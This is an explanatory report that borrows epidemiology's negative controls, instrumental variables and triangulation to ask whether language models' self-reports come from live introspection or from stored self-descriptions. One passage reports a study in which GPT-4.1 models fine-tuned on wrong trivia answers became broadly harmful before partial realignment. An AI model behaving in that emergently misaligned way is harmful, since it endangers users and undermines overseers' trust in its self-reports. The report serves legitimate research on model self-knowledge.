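# Using causal tools from epidemiology to tell learned self-description from live introspection in language models

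## Two explanations for a self-report that matches behavior

Researchers call a language model's statements about itself self-reports. A correct self-report can arise in more than one way, so it is hard to know how far to trust one. In the standard example, from January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to pick the riskier option in a series of economic choices. The training text never described the model as fond of risk, and *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as having no labels to show which option was risky. When Betley's team then asked the model about its attitude to risk, it described itself as risk-seeking.

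Betley's experiment used fine-tuning. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word-sized piece of text across a huge body of books, code and web pages. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes one case with about 4 trillion pieces of text for pretraining and 0.6 billion for the first stage of fine-tuning. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model has no access to the training examples when a user asks a question, so anything it retains from them is in the weights. A disposition is a tendency that fine-tuning instills and the model's choices reveal. In Betley's experiment, the weights came to hold a disposition toward risk.

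Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. A typical training item offered a choice between a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller reward for certain. They then asked the model very different questions: whether it preferred risk or safety, how fine-tuning had changed its choices between lotteries, and where it stood on a scale from 0 (complete risk aversion) to 100 (complete risk-seeking). The graders counted every answer as self-aware, even when the fine-tuning had altered only a very small set of added weights in one layer of the network. The finding is therefore robust, but its explanation is less clear.

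### A stored description or a live reading

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) give two possible explanations in *Self-Interpretability*. The model may have had access to its new tendency and reported it, or the training that made it choose risky options may also have made it describe itself as risk-seeking. Betley and colleagues had also left the question open.

The second possibility is learned self-description, in which training on bare choices stores a description that no example contained. Derek Shiller's online essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes this look ordinary. If a developer fine-tuned a model on dialogue in which Spider-Man announces criminal plans, one would expect the model to portray him as a villain elsewhere too, such as in comic-book summaries or forum threads about the films. Nobody would suppose that the model had introspected to produce that portrayal.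 Fine-tuning on risky choices could change the model's picture of "the assistant" in the same way, and the self-description would follow from that picture.

The other possibility is runtime self-access, or live introspection, in which the self-report depends on the model's disposition or state at the time it answers. Suppose someone could delete the model's risk-seeking disposition from the weights and leave everything else training stored. The model would no longer favor risky choices. Under learned self-description, it would still call itself risk-seeking, because that self-report never depended on the disposition. The self-report would change along with the choices if it came from runtime self-access.

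Nobody can perform that deletion cleanly. To test whether a report depends on a state, researchers instead try to change the state and see whether the report changes. But their intervention may affect the report by a route that does not pass through the state. This is called causal bypassing. Fine-tuning can cause it, and so can a hint in a prompt. The hint might sway a model's answer and separately get mentioned in its explanation, so that the explanation is right about the hint without having drawn on the hint's influence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve an experiment: a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer (the usual type of network for language) because its developers trained it to, not because it inspected its own architecture.

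Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found causal bypassing in a setting simple enough to check for it. They fine-tuned small models to report how active one particular neuron was at one particular word of a text. On new text, the reports correlated highly with the true values. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running. For neurons in late layers, at words well before the end of the text, the reports followed the overwritten values no better than chance. The models had probably learned to estimate the activation from cues in the text that normally correlate with it but don't change when the neuron is overwritten. Reports on neurons in early layers followed the overwritten values better when the word was close to the question, with correlations up to 0.86. Unlike Betley's model,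 these models were trained on the reports themselves, and one neuron's activity is very different from a taste for risk. Still, the result directly shows that a self-report can be accurate on every ordinary test and have little or no causal connection to its subject.

Even if a self-report is accurate, its source matters, mostly for cases that nobody has tested. Training can store only so many facts about a model, and a stored "I am risk-seeking" doesn't show whether the taste for risk extends from lotteries to, say, medical advice. A report that draws on the disposition could at least be right in such cases. Tang and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained further models on overwritten values as well as natural ones, so that a model could score well only if its report followed the neuron. These models did better on unfamiliar material than models with ordinary fine-tuning, and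 their advantage was larger on Bengali web text, where ordinary fine-tuning did poorly, than on English Wikipedia.

Stored descriptions can also go out of date. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own measured behavior. Self-prediction improved for the behavior in the records, but the fine-tuning also changed that behavior, so each model was partly describing itself as it was before fine-tuning.

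### The causal diagram and its coefficients

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when an exposure and an outcome are correlated. They have to determine whether one causes the other or both have a common cause. Here the model's disposition is the exposure, its self-report is the outcome, and the training data are the suspected common cause.

D stands for the fine-tuning data, B for the disposition and R for the self-report. An arrow of strength a runs from D to B because the data instill the disposition. A second arrow, of strength b, runs from B to R and represents runtime self-access. A third, of strength c, is the bypass, which runs directly from D to R. Pretraining priors, the habits and assumptions the model had before fine-tuning, may affect both B and R.

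Now imagine a large number of models, each fine-tuned on data with a different, randomly chosen degree of risk-taking. D is that degree, B is the risk-taking in the model's later choices, and R is its rating of its own risk-taking. Measure each in standard deviations from its average, and suppose that the effects are linear:

B = aD + u

R = bB + cD + v

The terms u and v represent everything else that affects B and R, including the pretraining priors. Substituting the first equation into the second gives R = (ab + c)D + bu + v. Because the experimenter chose D at random, D is independent of u and v, so the correlation between data and report is ab + c.

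The following numbers are invented, but they show the difficulty exactly. Let a = 0.8 in both columns.

| | Learned self-description | Runtime self-access |
|---|---|---|
| b (disposition to report) | 0 | 0.625 |
| c (data straight to report) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correlation of D and R: ab + c | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of B and R if priors play no part: b + ac | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| Effect of D on R if an experimenter fixes B: c | 0.5 | 0 |

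The whole correlation of 0.5 comes through the bypass in the first column and through the disposition, as 0.8 × 0.625, in the second. Randomizing the data guarantees that the 0.5 is an effect of training rather than a result of what the model was like before, but it identifies only the sum of the two routes. Every pair of values with 0.8b + c = 0.5 fits equally well, including b = 0.3125 and c = 0.25, where each route contributes half.

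The correlation between disposition and report, in the fourth row of the table, is 0.4 in one column and 0.625 in the other. Measuring it reliably separates the two explanations only if the condition about priors holds. Suppose that learned self-description is true, but that models that were bolder than average to begin with were also readier to call themselves bold. Then u and v are positively correlated. A correlation of about 0.43 between them raises the correlation of B and R from 0.4 to 0.625, which makes all three observable correlations identical in the two columns. A regression of R on both B and D would then wrongly return b = 0.625 and c = 0. Only the last row still differs, and measuring it requires an intervention on B.

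Shared priors of this kind are a practical worry. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that all but the smallest of the Qwen3 open models they tested described their own preferences better than chance before any fine-tuning on preferences. They suspect that common sense guides both the choices and the descriptions. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar pattern across twelve models and nine behavioral tests. When models read the exact test items and predicted their own behavior, the predictions correlated with the behavior at 0.24. When they were asked about capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28. The self-reports seem to rest largely on general beliefs about AI assistants, which models could easily learn from pretraining text.

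Retraining a model does not separate the two explanations. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made them broadly harmful, and then on correct answers, which partly reversed this. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 in the second step, and the models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Vaugrante and colleagues take this as a sign that self-assessment tracks a model's actual condition. It may, but the second round of training changed D and B together, and both columns of the table predict that R will change when that happens. In the two smaller models, the ratings recovered further than the behavior did. This could reflect a direct effect of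 the new data on the reports, but the two levels are hard to compare because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten responses to each prompt, while the self-rating was an average over several question formats.

Timing is also ambiguous. In one of the runs by Atkinson and colleagues, on randomly generated preferences, an early version of the model already chose much as intended (a correlation of 0.82 with the target), but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. So a model can learn a preference without yet reporting it accurately. Either explanation could account for this lag. Training might take longer to instill a description than a preference, or the preference might need more training before the model can draw on it to answer questions.

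### Broad and strong senses of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately lightweight definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. In the diagram, this roughly requires R to be accurate and b to be above zero. Atkinson and colleagues separate the same two conditions, which they call faithfulness (the report is accurate) and grounding (the report arises from the process it describes).

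Self-simulation meets this light standard. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) suggest it as a mechanism for answering questions such as whether the model's response to a given prompt would be an even or an odd number. The model could compute the response internally, without writing it out, and then report a property of it. Similarly, it could work out what it would do with an imagined lottery ticket and describe its attitude to risk accordingly. If its taste for risk were removed, the imagined choice would change and so would the description, which makes this a weak form of runtime self-access. Plunkett and colleagues call it a very limited kind of introspection, since it gives the model information about what it would output but not about why. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* is more critical, arguing that people can say whether they would agree that Lincoln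 was the 14th president just by considering whether he was, without examining their own beliefs.

Lindsey, who tests models by adding concepts to their internal activity and asking whether they notice, sets a stricter standard. Besides the report being accurate and grounded, the state must influence it only through processes inside the network. A model therefore fails if it infers its state by rereading its own output, as in a case that Comșa and Shanahan accept, where a model judges how random its sampling setting is from the text it has produced so far. Lindsey's last and most demanding criterion is that the report must come from a representation of the state as the model's own, and not simply translate the state into words. If a researcher stimulates the neurons that push a model toward the word "love", the model may well complete "I am thinking about" with "love". The sentence will be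 true, but the model need not have registered anything about itself before producing the word.

There is little evidence for runtime self-access in this strong sense, and Lindsey's support for it is only indirect. The interventions by Tang and colleagues produced reports that follow the neuron, but the researchers concede that these are direct translations, which the strong criterion excludes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same criteria and goes further, arguing that its models process information about an internal state and regulate whether to express it before an answer appears. The broad sense is enough for asking whether a self-report would survive the loss of the disposition, so this report uses "runtime self-access" in that sense from here on.

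Even the broad sense can be hard to apply to a disposition. A single answer exists, at least in early form, in the computation that produces it, but a taste for risk is a pattern over many choices. Blandfort and Pawar argue that no single run of the network contains such a pattern, so fine-tuning can install only a stored fact about it. This looks too strong for the risk experiment. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a single layer on risky or safe choices amounted to adding roughly the same direction to the model's internal activity at nearly every word, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the version trained on safe choices, that direction was close to words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Each run therefore seems to contain something that represents the disposition, and a self-report could draw on it.

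The same finding also allows a case that fits neither explanation clearly. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* proposes that the model may hold one stored item, roughly "the assistant likes risks", and use it both to choose and to describe itself. Erasing the item would change both the choices and the description, which would look like runtime self-access. If researchers blocked only its influence on the choices, the description would stay the same, which would look like learned self-description. Which explanation applies depends on whether B means the stored item or the choosing that follows from it, and researchers have to decide that before they can estimate b.

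## Negative controls, instrumental variables and triangulation in epidemiology

Epidemiologists want to know whether a vaccine, a diet or a cholesterol level changes people's health, but they often cannot assign these exposures at random, and people who differ in an exposure usually differ in other ways too. A difference that affects both the exposure and the outcome is called a confounder. Researchers usually measure confounders and adjust for them statistically, but this works only if they have measured all of them well. Negative controls, instrumental variables and triangulation are for cases where some confounders are probably unmeasured or poorly measured.

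### Negative controls

Negative controls come from the laboratory. An experimenter leaves the key ingredient out of a test and checks that nothing happens. If something does happen, another part of the setup must have caused it. Similarly, epidemiologists repeat their analysis on two variables that should have no causal connection and check whether an association still appears.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a guidance paper for epidemiologists, gives two conditions for a valid negative control, both taken from earlier work by Marc Lipsitch and colleagues. The first is the absence of a causal link. A negative-control outcome replaces the real outcome, and the exposure must not affect it, directly or indirectly. A negative-control exposure replaces the real exposure, and it must not affect the outcome. The second condition is a shared bias structure,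 meaning that whatever distorts the association of interest must also distort the control association. If the concern is confounding, the same unmeasured confounders must act on the substitute variable.

Murder can serve as a control outcome in studies of smoking and suicide. Some researchers have proposed that smoking leads to suicide through its effects on brain chemistry. Dekkers, Vandenbroucke and colleagues (2019) point out in *COSMOS-E* that smokers in large cohort studies are also more likely to be murdered. The proposed mechanism can't plausibly explain that, so smokers' circumstances may account for some of the association with suicide too. Treur, Lukas and colleagues (2024) describe research in *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* on whether antidepressants taken in pregnancy cause attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in the child.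 The researchers compared the mother's use with the father's, which was the control exposure. A father's pills do not reach the fetus, but he usually shares a household and a social background with the mother, and he also passes on genes.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, define a control exposure slightly more broadly. They allow it to affect the outcome, but only through the real exposure. The test then has to compare people with the same level of the real exposure.

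#### Influenza vaccine in older people

Health agencies recommended influenza vaccine for older people before there was good trial evidence in that age group, which made a placebo trial hard to justify ethically. Researchers therefore compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people in medical records. Lipsitch, Jha and Simonsen (2016), in *Observational studies and the difficult quest for causality*, report that these studies consistently estimated that the vaccine prevented as many as half of all winter deaths among older people. Critics thought this estimate was implausibly high.

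Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, tested the claim by following 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years. An influenza vaccine should prevent deaths only while influenza is circulating, so they used deaths outside influenza season as a control outcome. Each figure below is the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people, so 1 means no difference.

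| | Before the season | During the season | After the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospitalization for pneumonia | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of dying even before influenza began circulating. Jackson's team concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to account for the entire association between vaccination and lower mortality during influenza season. The vaccine may still have had an effect, but these data gave no good reason to believe it did.

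Both conditions look reasonable here. Lipsitch and colleagues note that some vaccines seem to affect deaths from causes other than their target infection, but they know of no such report for influenza vaccine. The bias is probably shared too, because someone too frail to get to a clinic in early autumn has a higher risk of death in both November and January.

The control outcome also let Jackson's team test their statistical adjustment. Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's medical records moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods, so it had made the problem worse. A later analysis led by Michael L. Jackson was more successful. According to the medical news site MDedge, the researchers began with an apparent 40% reduction in pneumonia risk before the season, which essentially disappeared once they controlled for frail and sick people in the sample.

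#### What a non-null result can mean

An association with a negative control shows that something is wrong, but the cause may not be confounding. Penning de Vries and Groenwold list selection, measurement error and missing data as other possible causes. Selection can produce an association without a confounder. In an example from Dekkers and colleagues, a hospital study compares men with prostate cancer to men admitted after traffic accidents. Drinking causes accidents, so the comparison group will contain unusually many drinkers, and alcohol will seem related to prostate cancer even if it has no effect.

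The assumption that there is no causal link may also be wrong. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review of influenza-vaccine studies, reports that Hak and colleagues challenged this assumption, suggesting that some influenza circulates in the months around the official season and that the illness can raise a person's risk of death for months afterwards. If so, some of the apparent benefit outside the season would be real. This could explain a weak association before the season, but it does not easily explain one that is stronger than the association in midwinter. The pattern in Jackson's data also appeared in Manitoba, where *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* covered about 140,000 older people over six seasons and found higher apparent effectiveness before the season than during it.

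#### Why a null result is weaker than it looks

Suppose instead that vaccinated and unvaccinated people had died at the same rate before the season. Bots and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about concluding that the groups were comparable. Two biases may have cancelled out. The control may share only some of the real outcome's confounders, in which case a null result is no evidence about the rest. Or the study may be too small to detect the association.

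Penning de Vries and Groenwold add that a small bias in the control association can accompany a large one in the association of interest. Suppose, in a linear model, that the two groups differ in average frailty by k, and that one unit of frailty raises the outcome of interest by d and the control outcome by g. Confounding then adds kd to the association of interest and kg to the control association. If g is a tenth of d, a bias of 0.20 in the association of interest comes with one of 0.02 in the control association. With a standard error of 0.02, the control result will usually not differ significantly from zero.

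Negative controls can also be poor at detecting biases that push estimates toward zero, such as random errors in recording who had the exposure. Bots and colleagues recommend positive controls for those biases. If an analysis fails to detect an effect known to exist, a null result for an uncertain effect is only weak evidence that the effect is absent.

Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand which bias they are looking for, which way it should shift the result, and how small an association they will treat as null. Few published studies give readers enough information to judge these choices. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Of those papers, 43.5% did not specify the type of bias, and only 4.3% explained why the control should be subject to the same bias.

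#### Correcting an estimate with a pair of controls

A negative control can detect bias if it shares the main association's confounders, but using it to remove that bias also requires the confounders to affect both associations equally strongly. With the influenza figures, dividing the in-season risk ratio by the pre-season one gives 0.56 / 0.39 = 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine raises deaths by 44%. Dividing by the post-season ratio gives 0.56 / 0.74 = 0.76, a 24% reduction. The bias seems to fade over the winter, perhaps because the frailest unvaccinated people die early, and nobody knows which control period has the same amount of bias as the season itself.

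A control exposure and a control outcome together can supply the missing scale. Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology*, work through the linear case. Let X be the exposure, Y the outcome, U the unmeasured confounder, V the control exposure and W the control outcome:

Y = βX + dU + noise

W = gU + noise

The aim is to find β. X does not appear in the equation for W, and V appears in neither equation, because the controls have no causal links of that kind. Suppose also that the average value of U among people with given values of X and V is pX + qV. Regressing Y and W on X and V then gives four coefficients:

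| | Coefficient of X | Coefficient of V |
|---|---|---|
| Regression of Y | β + dp | dq |
| Regression of W | gp | gq |

V has no effect on Y or W, so its coefficients come entirely from U. Dividing its coefficient for Y by its coefficient for W gives dq / gq = d / g, which is how much more strongly the confounder acts on the real outcome than on the control outcome. Multiplying gp by this ratio gives dp, the bias in the main result, and subtracting dp leaves β. In an invented example where the coefficients are 0.50 and 0.20 in the top row and 0.15 and 0.10 in the bottom row, the ratio is 2, the bias is 0.30 and the true effect is 0.20.

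This correction depends on more than the two basic conditions. Both controls must be associated with U, since gq would otherwise be zero. The relations must be linear or follow some other correctly specified form. And d / g must be the right conversion for all the confounding. If U is a mixture of frailty and poverty, and the two affect X in different proportions than they affect V, the correction will be wrong. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) suggests last year's influenza vaccine or a tetanus vaccine as the control exposure in influenza research. The basic version of its method also assumes that the vaccine works equally well at every level of the confounders and that vaccination itself does not influence who gets tested. Bots and colleagues warn that measurement error can make corrections based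 on control exposures unreliable. It is usually safer to use negative controls to detect bias than to correct it.

### Instrumental variables

Wong and colleagues instead used an instrumental variable to reanalyze a database in which a conventional analysis had found off-season "effects" of influenza vaccination. According to the systematic review, those effects disappeared. An instrumental variable, or instrument, changes the exposure much as a coin toss would. Researchers compare people by their value of the instrument, ignoring the choices and circumstances that otherwise determine who has the exposure.

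*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) lists the three conditions for a valid instrument. The instrument must be associated with the exposure (relevance), be unrelated to the confounders of exposure and outcome (independence), and affect the outcome only through the exposure (exclusion).

An instrument is easy to confuse with a negative control exposure because both must have no direct effect on the outcome. They differ in how they relate to the confounders.

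| | Control exposure | Control outcome | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must be related to | The unmeasured confounders | The unmeasured confounders | The exposure |
| Must be free of | Any effect on the outcome | Any effect of the exposure | The unmeasured confounders, and any separate effect on the outcome |
| What data can check | Whether it shares the measured confounders | Whether it shares the measured confounders | Its effect on the exposure, and its relation to the measured confounders |

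#### The Wald ratio

Let Z be the instrument, X the exposure and Y the outcome, and suppose again that effects are linear:

X = πZ + u

Y = βX + v

The terms u and v contain everything else that affects X and Y. Confounding makes them correlated, which is why an ordinary regression of Y on X gives the wrong answer. Independence means that Z is uncorrelated with both terms, and exclusion means that Z does not appear in the second equation. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

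Y = βπZ + βu + v

One unit of Z therefore changes Y by βπ on average and changes X by π. Researchers can estimate both quantities without confounding. The Wald ratio is the effect of the instrument on the outcome divided by its effect on the exposure:

βπ / π = β

Relevance keeps the denominator from being zero. For an instrument with two values, such as assignment to a treatment or control group, the ratio is the difference in average outcome divided by the difference in average exposure.

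The derivation also assumes that β is the same for everyone. If β varies, the ratio gives its average among the people whose exposure the instrument changes, which may not apply to anyone else. Even this holds only if the instrument doesn't raise some people's exposure and lower others'.

Now suppose exclusion fails, and Z has a separate effect γ on the outcome. The effect of Z on Y becomes βπ + γ, and the ratio becomes

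β + γ / π

In the diagram for language models, the direct arrow from training data to self-report is a γ of this kind. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the error caused by γ. The error is larger when the instrument has only a small effect on the exposure, because γ is divided by that effect, π.

#### A gene with a second route

Mendelian randomization uses genetic variants as instruments. People inherit their variants more or less at random from their parents, so the variants are mostly unrelated to the wealth, diet and habits that confound ordinary health studies. Lawlor and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of whether LDL cholesterol causes coronary heart disease, using variants in the HMGCR gene, which affect LDL cholesterol.

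Relevance is well established because these variants are known to affect LDL. Independence is plausible, though it can fail if a sample mixes ancestral groups that differ both in how common a variant is and in their rates of heart disease. Exclusion is the most worrying assumption. The variants mimic statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs that block the enzyme HMG-CoA reductase, and statins are also associated with a wide range of other lipids and fatty acids. If the variants change those substances independently of LDL, and the substances affect the heart, the gene has a second route to the disease, which geneticists call horizontal pleiotropy. The Wald ratio's estimate of LDL's effect would then wrongly include the effect of the other lipids.

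An example with invented figures shows how large the error can be. Suppose carriers of a variant have LDL 0.10 units lower than other people, and their log odds of heart disease are 0.05 lower. The Wald ratio is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5 per unit of LDL. If 0.02 of the difference in log odds came from other lipids, the true effect of LDL is 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3. A weaker variant that lowers LDL by 0.04 and has the same effect through other lipids would give a Wald ratio of (0.3 × 0.04 + 0.02) / 0.04 = 0.8.

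Researchers could not detect the problem using any statistic from this one variant. They can measure π and check whether carriers resemble non-carriers on measured confounders, but a correlation between gene and disease looks the same whichever route produced it, so they have to argue for exclusion from biology. They can also compare variants that affect LDL by different biological paths. If all of them satisfy exclusion, their Wald ratios should agree apart from chance, whereas unrelated side effects would usually scatter them. When many variants are available, Lawlor and colleagues recommend checking the basic ratio with methods that partly relax the exclusion condition.

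Even when exclusion holds, errors in the denominator can bias the estimate. In another example from Lawlor and colleagues, a trial assigned 958 women with mild gestational diabetes to extra treatment or usual care. Dividing the difference in birthweight by the difference in the mothers' blood glucose should give the effect of glucose. But nobody monitored glucose in the usual-care group during the trial, so the team had to use those women's starting levels. Glucose normally rises late in pregnancy, so the true difference between the groups was probably larger than the one used, which would make the ratio too high. An instrumental variable analysis therefore needs accurate measures of both the exposure and the outcome.

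### Triangulation

Every design so far rests on something that its own data can't fully check. Triangulation means answering the same causal question with several methods that would go wrong for different reasons. Lawlor and colleagues propose five minimum criteria:

1. Researchers compare at least two approaches, and ideally more, whose main sources of bias are different and unrelated.
2. The approaches address the same underlying causal question.
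3. The comparison allows for differences in when the exposure happened and how long it lasted.
4. Researchers acknowledge the main sources of bias in each approach.
5. They state the expected direction of each main bias where they can. Ideally, some of the approaches have biases in opposite directions.

Treur and colleagues turn this into a planning guide. Researchers draw the causal diagram, choose methods, work out how each bias would affect the result, and write down the results they expect before analysing the data. Otherwise they could too easily find a bias afterwards to explain away any result that doesn't fit.

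#### Agreement under the same bias

Observational studies agreed closely that people who ate a diet rich in beta-carotene were less likely to die of heart disease, but randomized trials of beta-carotene supplements found no benefit. Dekkers and colleagues think that other aspects of a healthy diet and lifestyle had probably confounded all the observational studies to a similar extent. More studies with the same confounding would have made the average estimate more precise but no more accurate.

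Changing the statistical method is not enough either if the data stay the same. The Manitoba researchers adjusted for age, income, illness and other factors, and also used propensity scores, which summarize how likely each person was to get vaccinated. Both approaches increased the apparent effectiveness of the vaccine. But both used the same records, so neither could correct for frailty if the records did not capture it. For this reason, Lawlor and colleagues do not count such comparisons as triangulation.

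Two quite different designs can also share a flaw. A clinical trial can estimate the effect of LDL cholesterol on heart disease by using random assignment to a statin as the instrument, and a genetic study can use the HMGCR variants, which affect the same enzyme that statins block. If blocking that enzyme also changes other lipids that affect heart disease, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction. Variants that affect LDL by an unrelated path would be a much better check on the trial.

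#### Using the direction of bias

Suppose one method gives an estimate of 0.3 and its bias can only raise the estimate, while another gives 0.2 and its bias can only lower it. Leaving chance aside, the true effect lies between 0.2 and 0.3. If both biases raise the estimate, we can conclude only that the effect is no larger than 0.2, and it could be zero.

Lawlor and colleagues apply this reasoning to breastfeeding and later body mass index. Across a large set of cohort studies, people who had been breastfed had a lower body mass index on average. But in rich countries, wealthier and better-educated mothers are more likely to breastfeed, which would exaggerate any protective effect. The researchers therefore compared a British cohort with five low- and middle-income countries where better-off mothers were equally or less likely to breastfeed. Longer breastfeeding was associated with a lower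 index in the British cohort but not in the other countries.

A trial in Belarus with about 17,000 mothers provided a test with a different weakness. A program to promote breastfeeding greatly increased it, but the children's body mass index at ages six and eleven was no different from that of children outside the program. The program might have encouraged healthier habits in general, which would violate the exclusion restriction, but that would have made the children in the program thinner, so it can't easily explain the lack of a difference.

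Lawlor's team also ran a negative control study, in which the outcomes were pigeons or mice getting into the family home. Breastfeeding can hardly affect either, but social circumstances may affect both. Breastfed children were less likely to have obesity at seven, and the association with pigeons was in the same direction and about as large. The association with mice was stronger and in the opposite direction, as the team had expected from how the confounders related to each pest. Comparisons between siblings were too imprecise to add much. The combined evidence suggested that breastfeeding has no meaningful effect on body mass index, and it was more convincing than another large cohort study could have been.

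Disagreement between methods can also be informative. Lawlor and colleagues re-examined a comparison by Ference and colleagues of three estimates of how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. The genetic estimate was the largest, followed by those from cohort studies and then drug trials. The expected biases should have produced nearly the reverse order, by exaggerating the cohort and trial results and leaving the genetic one roughly correct. Length of exposure explains the order better, since the genetic variants had lowered blood pressure for an average of about 55 years, against 13 years of follow-up in the cohorts and fewer than 5 in the trials. Once the researchers allowed for this, the three results were broadly consistent.

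Lawlor and colleagues do not average results like these into a single figure. Averaging assumes that each study gives an unbiased estimate of the same effect, and triangulation deliberately combines methods for which this assumption is doubtful. Triangulation gives better evidence about whether an effect exists, and in which direction, than about its exact size.

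## Random preferences instilled by fine-tuning, treated as an instrument

An instrument has to change the exposure at random. Plunkett and colleagues did something close to this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to have preferences chosen by a random number generator. They did not describe their experiment as using an instrument.

### One hundred shoppers with random tastes

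The researchers set up 100 fictional agents, each choosing one kind of item. Macbeth was shopping for a condo, Thor for a refrigerator and Jason Bourne for a central vacuum system. Each agent's options differed on five attributes, which for the vacuum systems were suction power, noise level, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration efficiency. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Bourne was as likely to want a loud vacuum as a quiet one. They scored each option by putting its attributes on a common scale, multiplying each by its weight and adding the results. The agent always chose the option with the higher score.

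Both models trained on the same 5,000 choices, 50 for each agent. An example gave two options and the agent's pick, and never the weights. The experiment then compares three sets of numbers:

- The **target weights** are the random numbers behind the training choices. They play the part of D, the fine-tuning data.
- The **learned weights** measure B, the disposition. The model made 50 new choices for each agent, and the researchers used logistic regression to find the weights that best accounted for them.
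- The **reported weights** are R. The model saw two options and had to state, from −100 to 100, how heavily it believed it had weighted each attribute in deciding between them, without giving the decision. The researchers averaged the answers to ten such prompts per agent.

Every choice and every report had its own context window, so a model could not work out its weights by looking back at its choices.

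| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target with learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned with reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights with the base model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues gave the report prompts to the original models, without the fine-tuning. If common sense about condos and vacuum cleaners were enough to guess the learned weights, the original models would have guessed them too. The 95% intervals for the fine-tuned models' reports (0.47 to 0.62 and 0.42 to 0.59) are far above those for the original models (0.02 to 0.19 and −0.09 to 0.08).

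In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are skeptical of most research on introspection in models but consider this the most carefully controlled positive result so far. They add that an outsider who sees enough of the model's choices can estimate the weights, as the researchers themselves did, so the model has privileged access only compared with an observer who sees a single context.

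When a prompt begins with "imagine you are Macbeth", the model might report what it has learned about Macbeth, much as it might know a character's taste from a novel, rather than introspecting. Later runs without the characters gave similar results, so the correlations do not depend on the role-play. But even in those runs, the model might be reporting what it has learned about "the assistant".

### Relevance, independence and exclusion

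The earlier diagram represented many hypothetical models, each with its own randomly chosen training data. Here there are only two models, but each has 500 randomly chosen weights (100 agents with five attributes each), which can take the place of the many models. The correlations measure whether attributes with high target weights also have high learned and reported weights.

The random target weights meet both the relevance and independence conditions better than most instruments in epidemiology do. They correlate with the learned weights at 0.84 and 0.87, and because they were generated at random, they don't depend on what the models were like beforehand.

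The design does not guarantee the remaining assumption, exclusion. Fifty choices in which Macbeth turns down high ceilings could teach a model to choose low ceilings for him and, separately, to say that he dislikes high ones. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test for this possibility. Singh and colleagues also leave it open. The controls deal well with guessing from the input, but accurate reports could still come from stored facts.

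### What the Wald ratio estimates

Suppose a researcher ignores this and calculates the Wald ratio anyway. In the notation of the diagram, the effect of the data on the report is ab + c and their effect on the disposition is a, so the ratio is

(ab + c) / a = b + c/a

In the invented example, a is 0.8 and the data correlate with the report at 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Under runtime self-access, b is 0.625 and c is zero, so the ratio equals the true effect of the disposition on the report. Under learned self-description, b is zero and c is 0.5, so the disposition has no effect on the report, but the ratio is still 0.625.

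Geneticists can reduce this kind of error by finding a stronger variant, but better fine-tuning would help much less. Even if the model learned the target weights perfectly, so that a was 1, the ratio would be b + c, which still includes the whole bypass.

Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015), in *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments*, offer a remedy that uses many instruments of different strengths. They plot each variant's effect on the outcome against its effect on the exposure and fit a line without forcing it through the origin. If the variants' direct effects, which bypass the exposure, are unrelated to their strengths, the slope estimates the exposure's true effect on the outcome and the intercept estimates the average direct effect.

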